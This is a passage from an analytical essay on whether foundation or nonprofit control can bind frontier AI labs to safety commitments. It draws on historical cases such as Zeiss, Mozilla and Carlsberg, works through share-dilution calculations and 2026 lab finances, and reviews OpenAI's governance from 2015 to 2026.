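By the early 2000s, the statute was under commercial pressure. Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott were legally parts of the foundation, so each was liable for the other's debts, and foreign business partners were unfamiliar with the arrangement. After Germany's Federal High Court ruled on a dispute over an earlier change to the statute, Schott's advisory board voted unanimously to turn the business into a stock corporation. The board included elected workers' representatives, and the foundation's commissioner also had to approve, according to *Green light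 for SCHOTT AG* (2004). Zeiss made the same change, and in *Carl Zeiss Restructures* (2004) its chief executive called it crucial to the company's growth targets.

The foundation remained the only shareholder of both companies. Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure* says the foundation modernised its statute "without changing the principles and objectives of our founder". A foundation would naturally describe its own reform that way, but the workers' votes give the claim some support. The reform also extended the statute's employee rights to all Schott staff in Germany, according to *SCHOTT Is Now a Stock Corporation*.

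A detailed charter can thus protect other people's interests for more than a century. But Abbe's charter had advantages that a lab's would lack. Workers knew whether Zeiss had paid their pensions, while the public can't easily tell whether a lab has skipped a safety test. Workers also had representatives present when the companies changed their legal form, while the public has no representative on a lab's board. German law also came to require much of what Abbe had promised from both Zeiss and its German competitors, which made his promises cheaper to keep.

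### Mozilla and its largest customer

Mozilla's business is closer to an AI lab's. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, created in 2003, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, the American company that makes the Firefox browser. The foundation's mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone, and it describes users' privacy and security as fundamental in its published principles.

No outside investor owns any of the Mozilla Corporation, but most of its revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor. In 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer told a US court that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that Google supplied about 85% of that, which means Google provided roughly three-quarters of the total.

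The Mozilla Corporation's managers negotiate with Google, and the Mozilla Foundation can replace them. California's attorney general could step in if the foundation abandoned its charitable purpose. Firefox's users have no vote, though they can switch browsers. Programmers can also copy Firefox's public code and build their own version, as several groups have done, but critics of an AI lab can't do this if the lab keeps its models private.

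Mozilla has compromised under competitive pressure. In 2014 it agreed to support copy-protection technology that it thought was bad for the open web, although no investor forced it to. Other browsers already supported the technology, and Mozilla's managers feared that Firefox would lose users who wanted to watch films, and with them its influence. A lab's directors could likewise argue that they must release a risky model to keep the lab's users and influence.

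Mozilla has also acted against Google's interests. In 2019 Firefox began to block many advertising trackers by default, although Google makes most of its money from advertising. This suggests that a company can oppose the one customer it depends on. But privacy was one of the main reasons to choose Firefox over Chrome, so the decision may have been good for Mozilla's business.

Mozilla's recent record is harder to judge. It bought an advertising technology company in 2024, and in 2025 it removed a promise never to sell users' data, explaining that some laws define a "sale" very broadly. Critics saw this as a drift from its mission toward profit. Mozilla could reply that it needs other income to depend less on Google. Also in 2025, it argued in court against a proposal to ban Google's payments, even though the case was about Google's illegal monopoly in search. The judge allowed the payments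 to continue.

Mozilla's foundation owned every share of its company but still depended on Google, much as OpenAI's nonprofit still depended on Microsoft despite holding the votes.

### How often foundations sell or rewrite their charters

Five famous cases can't show how often foundations drift from their founding purpose, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many have sold their companies or changed their purposes. Eldar and Ørberg report that Danish regulators have approved sales of foundation-owned companies, but they give no rate. Børsting and colleagues measured how often foundations' stakes shrink, but a foundation with a smaller stake may still control the company. Lists of today's foundation-owned companies don't provide a rate either, because they leave out companies that foundations have sold, such as Wellcome.

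A simple count of charter changes would also be misleading, because it would give minor and major changes equal weight. An earlier version of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* refers to Novozymes, and the current version refers to Novonesis, the company's name since a merger. A count would treat that update the same as deleting medical research from the foundation's purposes. A useful study would separate changes that update a charter from changes that weaken it, and record who asked for them.

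The evidence is better on whether the money reaches the charity. In the 1982 Danish survey, foundations put 78% of their income into building up their own finances. Eldar and Ørberg also describe a foundation whose wholly owned company paid out 6% of its surplus, only half of which went to the foundation's stated purposes. Regulators told the foundation to use its power as owner to get more from the company. Another foundation spent all its income on a holiday house used mainly by its board members, and had to sell it after the regulator intervened. In a 2021 study, the law professor Brian Galle found that managers of private foundations in the United States diverge from donors' preferences after the donors die.

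Danish and American law now require foundations to pay out more, and Eldar and Ørberg consider the problem of foundations giving too little largely solved. But a regulator would find it much harder to spot a lab's carelessness about safety than missing grants, which show up in a foundation's accounts.

Slow drift may matter less for a lab than for a brewery. If 1% of foundations gave up control each year, about 40% would have done so after fifty years, but only about 10% after ten. If the greatest danger from AI comes within a decade, a single decision under intense pressure is a bigger concern than slow drift, and we can't predict how a board would make that decision from an average rate in quieter industries.

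### Very few cases resemble a duty to forgo profit for safety

None of the foundations in these five histories stopped its company from selling a profitable product because the product might hurt outsiders. Zeiss and Mozilla are partial matches, since both accepted some limits on how they made money, but neither had to raise billions of dollars from investors while doing so.

The Hershey trust gave up the most money for people outside the charity, perhaps $850 million by Klick and Sitkoff's estimate. A public official and a court forced it to, and the aim was to protect local jobs, not public safety. Novo Nordisk's foundation acted on its own initiative, but its aim was to make the company more competitive.

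Ship certification is a closer comparison. Det Norske Veritas and its British counterpart, Lloyd's Register, are both owned by foundations, and Eldar and Ørberg class both as socially oriented. Either can lose a customer by refusing to certify an unsafe ship, much as a lab can lose revenue by holding back a model. But a certificate is valuable only if insurers and ports trust it, so over time strictness helps the inspectors earn money. An AI lab's customers pay mainly for what its models can do, so its foundation would more often have to choose between safety and income.

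## How much capital can a company raise under foundation control?

Foundation-owned ship certifiers can fund themselves from fees, but a frontier AI lab sells new shares every year or so, and each sale reduces its foundation's share of the company. A foundation that sets up the share classes beforehand can still keep voting control through a very long series of sales. The tighter limits on fundraising are the price investors will pay and the terms they can demand when the lab is short of money.

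### Counting votes

Suppose a foundation owns all of a lab, and in each funding round the lab sells new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company. The foundation buys none of them, so each round leaves it with 80% of its previous stake. After *n* rounds it owns:

stake = 0.8^*n*

If every share has one vote, the foundation still holds 51% of the votes after three rounds. It loses its majority in the fourth, when its stake falls to 41%.

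Now suppose that each of the foundation's shares has ten votes and each new share has one. If the foundation's stake is *s*, its portion of the votes is:

votes = 10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

The foundation has a majority of the votes as long as its ownership share, *s*, is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. It owns 10.7% of the lab after ten rounds and 8.6% after eleven, so it now keeps its majority until the eleventh round.

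| Rounds | Foundation's stake | Votes at one per share | Votes at ten per foundation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 91% |
| 4 | 41% | 41% | 87% |
| 7 | 21% | 21% | 73% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 55% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 48% |

A foundation that holds a share with the right to elect the lab's directors never loses control, even if the lab sells every claim on its profits.

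A highly valued lab can also raise a great deal by selling well under 20% of itself. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees, and $26 billion from a separate sale to seven technology companies. The new shares made up roughly a tenth of the company. A sole owner could make six sales of that size and keep 53% of the shares, raising about $700 billion at November's price.

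### Price and bargaining power

Investors who can't vote out bad directors usually pay less for their shares, and the discount depends heavily on how well the law protects them. In the 1990s, Luigi Zingales estimated that voting shares cost about 82% more than non-voting shares in Milan, but only about 10% more in the United States. This means non-voting shares sold at discounts of about 45% and a little under 10%, respectively.

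Suppose investors in the funding rounds above value the lab 10% lower because a foundation controls it. The same money then buys them 21.7% of the company in each round instead of 20%, and after four rounds the original owner has 38% instead of 41%. With a 45% discount, like the one in Milan, the original owner would have only 22%.

A foundation holding a share that elects the board would keep control in either case and lose only income. It might accept that loss if its mission is the lab's conduct, but the lab's employees, who can leave, would also own less of the company.

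Bargaining power is more dangerous because an investor can use it to ask for control. In the earlier example, a lab with nine months of cash had to consider an investor's demand for looser release rules. With three years of cash, it could refuse and look for another investor. How long a lab can survive without new money may therefore be a better indicator of its foundation's control than the number of votes the foundation holds.

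### Three older companies that needed money

For decades the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's share capital. This made large share issues very expensive for the foundation, because it had to put up 51 kroner of every 100 that Carlsberg raised. In 2007 the foundation relaxed the rule so that it needed only a little over 25% of the capital, as long as it kept at least 51% of the votes.

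Carlsberg soon made use of the change. In 2008 it joined Heineken in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle for about £7.8 billion, mainly to get full control of a fast-growing Russian business that it had shared with the British company. To help pay for the purchase, Carlsberg raised about 30.5 billion kroner by offering shareholders one new share for each share they held.

Under the old rule, the foundation would have had to find more than 15 billion kroner. If it had bought none of the new shares, its stake would have halved to about 26%. It bought some and ended up with about 30% of the capital. It still kept roughly three-quarters of the votes, because some of Carlsberg's shares carry ten times as many votes as the others.

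Carlsberg's foundation kept firm control while the company raised a very large sum, but it did so by loosening a decades-old rule that had begun to limit growth. The board of a lab's foundation might likewise loosen a rule that protected safety if that rule limited growth.

The Krupp Foundation had no special shares to protect its control. It inherited the whole German steel group after Alfried Krupp died in 1967, and the Iranian state bought about a quarter of the company in the 1970s. Mergers with two other steelmakers then made the foundation a minority owner of ThyssenKrupp. In 2013 it held 25.3%, just above the 25% of votes needed to block changes to a German company's charter.

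That year ThyssenKrupp needed money after heavy losses on steel mills in Brazil and the United States. It issued new shares equal to 10% of the existing ones. The foundation bought none, so its stake fell to 23% and it lost its power to block changes. A similar share issue in 2017 reduced the stake to 21%. The foundation relied on ThyssenKrupp's dividends, which the company had suspended, so the company's losses left both of them short of cash. A lab's foundation would have this problem too if all its wealth were in the lab.

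The foundation was never at risk of losing its votes at Triodos Bank, which lends only to projects it considers good for society or the environment. For years, investors traded their depository receipts through the bank at a price based on its accounts, and the bank bought back receipts only up to a limit.

In 2020 too many investors wanted to sell their Triodos receipts. The bank suspended trading in March, resumed it in October and suspended it again in January 2021, when the price was €84. More than 40,000 investors had no normal way to get their money out. Trading resumed in 2023 on an outside platform, where the price fell to less than half its old level within months. The bank later decided to list the receipts on the Amsterdam stock exchange.

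Triodos kept its mission and its foundation's votes, but it could not easily raise new equity while its existing investors were unable to sell their holdings. Investors with little say over a company need a way to sell, and labs can offer one. Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides that non-voting shares generally convert into voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

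### How much the labs need

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so most of its financial figures come from people who spoke to reporters. Its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

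Reports of OpenAI's losses differ. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put the third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, cited a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion. The least certain figure is the $750 billion in computing commitments through 2030 reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

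Anthropic had to disclose more in its IPO prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that in the first half of the year the company took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent.

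| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 or $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Largest sum raised in 2026 | $122 billion (March) | $117.6 billion (November) |
| Cash | Not public | $146.6 billion in September, including a credit line |
| Computing and related commitments | $750 billion through 2030 | $900.9 billion through 2045 |

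Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote in late October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. November's sales have since brought the total raised to nearly $260 billion, and an amended filing on 10 November put the commitments at $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

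The cash figure is plausible but harder to check. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Nolan's $146.6 billion for the end of September includes a credit line. Adding November's proceeds to Nolan's figure gives roughly $260 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has spent since September.

By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money by October. It raised much more because it has to order computing capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Amodei has said that Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little and could be unable to pay if it orders too much.

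These commitments can put pressure on a lab even if no investor does. According to Tully, Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of a group of computing contracts worth $630 billion. If it holds back a model and loses revenue, it still has to pay for the computers.

But Anthropic could draw on its reserves during a delay. If holding back a model for six months cost it a fifth of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, it would lose $6.8 billion, less than 3% of the money it had available after the IPO. OpenAI expects to burn more than $3 billion a month in 2027 even without such a delay, so its next investors probably have more bargaining power than Anthropic's.

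Altman played down such pressure in September, when he ruled out an IPO in 2026. He told Fortune that safety concerns made it a bad time to go public and that "we don't feel pressure on that" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The delay is some evidence of patience, but OpenAI can still raise money privately. Radar Digital reported in December that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, about six months of its expected cash burn in 2027.

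### Conditions attached to the money

Investors have already used OpenAI's need for money to change its structure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that investors could reclaim if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

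OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit kept control, but this is only weak evidence that investors had objected more to the cap on their returns than to nonprofit control. State attorneys general had also pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. The restructuring does show that investors can change a lab's structure without outvoting anyone.

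The money also arrived in stages, which gave the investors more power relative to the foundation. A company still waiting for half of $40 billion can't ignore an investor's complaint as easily as one that has already received the full amount.

DeepMind had even less bargaining power, because Google, which bought the London lab in 2014, paid all its bills. After the sale, DeepMind's founders spent years asking for an independent legal structure, and considered the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused and ended the talks.

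DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt that year. By then the founders had sold their shares and could do little except threaten to leave. They might have won more concessions in 2014, when Google still needed them to agree to the sale. A foundation likewise has the best chance of securing its powers before the lab depends on an investor.

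Anthropic's suppliers have also made some of their funding conditional. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public version. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

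A revenue target gives a lab a reason to release a model even if the investor never mentions safety. Suppose Anthropic is about to reach a target that would trigger a $10 billion investment, and its safety test results then justify a six-month delay. The delay would cost it six months of sales and might also postpone the investment or lose it altogether.

The IPO reduced this problem. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Google and AMD's purchases in November turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash. Under their agreements, Google now offers another $10 billion and AMD up to $2.5 billion. Zinner also points out that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

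### Investors who bought shares with almost no say

Defenders of foundation control can point out that some of the world's largest companies have bought shares in Anthropic that carry no ordinary votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Together they had invested about $51 billion. Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought another $16 billion of non-voting shares in November.

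This is good evidence that a lab can raise tens of billions of dollars without giving up votes. But most of these buyers also sell to Anthropic and get a lot of their money back through those sales. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. That is more than four times what the two companies invested. A pension fund that bought the same shares would not get such contracts.

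Amazon and Google also have other ways to influence Anthropic. Customers who bought its models through cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google may prefer to have no votes, because competition regulators would look harder at a company that helped control its rival. Lichtenberg notes a similar arrangement from 1997, when Microsoft rescued Apple by buying non-voting shares.

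The public investors are better evidence because they have no supply contracts. In the IPO, they paid $93.5 billion for shares whose holders cannot choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. They paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed days earlier. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, even though the main American indexes had hit seven-month lows. The shares fell to $88.91 the next day.

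Anthropic's valuation also rose from $965 billion in its May funding round (Anthropic, 2026) to $1.5 trillion at the IPO. Investors may still have discounted the shares for their weak rights, since Tully had reported an expected value of $1.8 to $2 trillion in October. The size of any discount is unknown because we can't observe what investors would have paid for shares with ordinary voting rights.

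These sales show that investors will accept a board they can't elect, but not that they would accept one that often gave up large profits. Buyers may have expected Anthropic's directors to run a very profitable company, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does. Investors' reaction to a year-long delay of an important model would be better evidence than an IPO of whether they would accept such losses.

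### A lab that pays its own way

A lab could refuse any investor who wanted votes or a say over its structure, but it would then have to fund itself from revenue, loans and non-voting shares. Eldar and Ørberg point out that a foundation of this kind would not normally take large dividends, so the lab could put all its profit into research and computing.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of what such a lab could afford to spend on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue, spent $5.6 billion on computing and made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion. Had it spent that profit on computing too, the total would have been about $6.6 billion, or 57% of revenue. The same share of the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue would be about $9.6 billion, or $39 billion a year.

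Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, the company would be about $32 billion short. The non-voting shares it sold in November raised $26 billion, so it would need to borrow only about $6 billion. This would cost about $540 million a year at the 9% interest that Broadcom, one of its chip suppliers, charges on its loans.

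Revenue growth could also close the gap. The lab could pay the whole $70.7 billion from revenue if revenue reached about $31 billion a quarter, 83% more than in the third quarter of 2026. That is a large increase, but Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% in the previous three months.

Anthropic's later bills are harder to meet. Its commitments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 come to about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year. To pay that from revenue, it would need a little over $200 billion in revenue a year, about three times the current rate. It could order less computing, but then its models might fall behind and its revenue might drop.

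Borrowing the difference would bring back some of the pressure the lab was trying to avoid. Broadcom's loans, worth up to $42 billion, cover the rent on its equipment, and the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the full amount at once, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Loans made during what the contract calls a "breach period" carry 13% interest. Broadcom gets no votes from the loans, but Anthropic still needs enough revenue to repay them.

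This estimate also makes the idea look more feasible than it is, because it starts with a lab that already has billions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic built that business with investors' money. A new lab would have nothing to reinvest, which was OpenAI's position in 2019. OpenAI would still struggle to fund itself from revenue today. It spent at least $20.9 billion and took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to cut its spending by more than half to break even.

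### Would a slower lab still matter?

How far behind a self-funded lab would fall depends on how fast the others grow. If the leading lab doubles its spending on computing every year, a lab that spends half as much is one year behind. If the smaller lab increases its spending by only 50% a year, after three years it will spend about a fifth as much as the leader and be more than two years behind.

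A lab's spending only partly predicts how good its models are. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek, then funded by its founder's hedge fund, released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. A lab can copy published methods, and it may find cheaper ones. A self-funded lab might therefore stay closer to the leader than one would expect from its budget, but it probably wouldn't lead.

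A foundation-controlled lab a few months behind the frontier could still do useful safety research on models much like the most capable ones. It could show regulators that a careful testing programme is affordable, and give researchers who worry about safety another place to work. It could also more easily hold back a model with a dangerous defect, because no investor could threaten to withhold the next payment.

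The lab could do much less about abilities that other labs have already released, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It would have more freedom to keep its safety commitments, but keeping them would protect fewer people.

Anthropic does not seem willing to accept that position. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Directors who believe this will see a smaller budget as a threat to the mission as well as to profits, and may agree to investors' conditions they would otherwise refuse.

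## OpenAI under nonprofit control, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is the closest thing to a direct test of foundation ownership at a frontier AI lab. A nonprofit has controlled it since 2015, while it grew from a research group funded by donations into a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. The nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him within five days. They later proposed giving up control of the company, but dropped the plan after two state attorneys general intervened.

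### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, filed with California's charity regulator, describes it as a "non-stock corporation", which has no shareholders (OpenAI, 2017). OpenAI's stated purpose became ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

In 2019, OpenAI created a company controlled by this nonprofit to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit on their investment would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board managed the company directly, so investors had no company board to elect. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company. OpenAI also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

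On paper, this structure was a stronger lock than almost any older foundation has. The nonprofit chose the managers, the mission came before profit, and the cap limited what investors could gain by pushing the mission aside. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held only about a 2% stake, plus a claim on profits above the caps, so an ordinary delay would have cost it little.

### Five days in November 2023

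By November 2023 the board consisted of three employees (Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The four directors did not need anyone else's approval. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public.

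Microsoft had other ways to respond. It supplied OpenAI's computing, and much of its investment was computing time it had not yet delivered. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the people and the rights to carry on by itself if OpenAI disappeared.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The dismissal had put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Some investors looked into suing the board, but they had invested under company documents that put the mission first.

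On 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The old directors won some concessions from Altman, who did not immediately get his board seat back and accepted an outside investigation.

For that investigation, the law firm WilmerHale held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also said that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman rejoined the board when the summary came out.

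The summary warrants some caution because it came from a board that had already decided to keep Altman. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors and had given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Both versions can be true. The directors may not have been trying to stop any particular model, but a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about the subject.

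Critics conclude that the nonprofit's control was a formality. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least that month. Any later director who considers opposing the company's managers knows that most of the directors who last did so lost their seats.

Defenders can answer that the directors had real power but used it badly. The directors gave the staff no specific reason, had no permanent successor ready and did not prepare their most important supplier. A board that announced a failed safety test and asked for a three-month delay might have kept the support of much of the staff, especially if it left a popular chief executive in his job.

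The defenders are right that the November 2023 dispute was not over a release, so it doesn't show how such a dispute would end. But dismissing the chief executive is a foundation's strongest sanction. If managers believe the board can't carry it out, they have less reason to obey a smaller order, such as a request for more testing. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace seven directors in 2025 because no supplier was offering to hire the company's whole workforce, as Microsoft had offered to do with OpenAI's.

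### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the plan that OpenAI published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with a separate charitable programme. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their power over the business, because they supervise charities and a charity would no longer have controlled it.

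Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing OpenAI's intentions two months earlier, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the terms. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. OpenAI largely agrees. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general and was better for it.

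OpenAI was less accommodating towards its other critics. Ten days after the reversal, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

The reversal is encouraging for supporters of foundation ownership, but the nonprofit's own board deserves little of the credit. Its directors had proposed the plan when investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring. As at Hershey, the foundation's board was ready to give up control, and public officials prevented it.

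The officials also had interests of their own, as Pennsylvania's did. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's first promise is to keep its headquarters in California, and the opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state. The department's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this promise alongside the concessions on safety and charitable assets. However, OpenAI may still move if the nonprofit's board thinks the mission requires it.

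### What the 2025 agreements say

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
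|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Managed it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints every director and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
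| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares. While it holds them, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California agreement, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the business or a large part of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new shares that would carry votes for directors. It also needs approval for any charter change that would single out the Class N shares for harm.

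The other shareholders' one power over the board is voting to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the foundation's stake fell to 10%, that figure would drop to 74%. The foundation would choose the replacement in either case, so investors could remove a director who held back a model but couldn't choose a successor who would release it.

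In the agreement with the California Department of Justice, the most important clause for a safety commitment requires the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. In the earlier example of a $5 billion delay, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' $4 billion loss.

This doesn't guarantee that the directors would delay a release. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that people will benefit sooner if the company releases the model now. The agreements also don't define "safety and security". Holding back a model that helps people build weapons surely falls under the term, but lobbying against a safety law or moving computers from safety research to a new product may not. The directors can weigh profit again in any decision that falls outside the term.

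The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand safety measures for a particular model, "up to and including halting the release", even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee dates from 2024, and Altman sat on it until September of that year. The California agreement also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

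Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. The company must also lend staff, research and technology to the foundation free of charge. If the two boards disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. This right is valuable to an overseer that depends on the lab for information, and few of the older foundations would have needed it.

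The agreements place weaker limits on the foundation giving up control. Under California's agreement, the foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to part with the Class N shares. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Bonta could use that time to go to court, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but the agreement does not require his consent. To give up control, the Novo Nordisk Foundation would need approval from two-thirds of its board and from the Danish regulator.

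The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promises there to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Such language alone is weak evidence of commitment. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes a similar promise to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, which has no nonprofit owner. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise to stop and assist is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

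### Who sits on the two boards

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

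The overlap between the boards undermines the foundation's power to appoint and remove directors. If the company's board makes a bad decision about a model, the nine people who sit on both have to decide, as directors of the foundation, whether to dismiss themselves. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish data, companies did best when one or two of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, whereas OpenAI has nine out of eleven. The agreements' main remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, which the company's compliance officer helps to provide.

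Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six with such ties among the ten directors in office that summer. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The company's board itself decides whether a director with such ties counts as independent.

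The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI and later advised the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said he would also join the SSC and be a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI had earlier said that an existing director would leave the company's board. Instead, it met Delaware's condition by adding a new person, which left the number of directors who sit on both boards unreduced.

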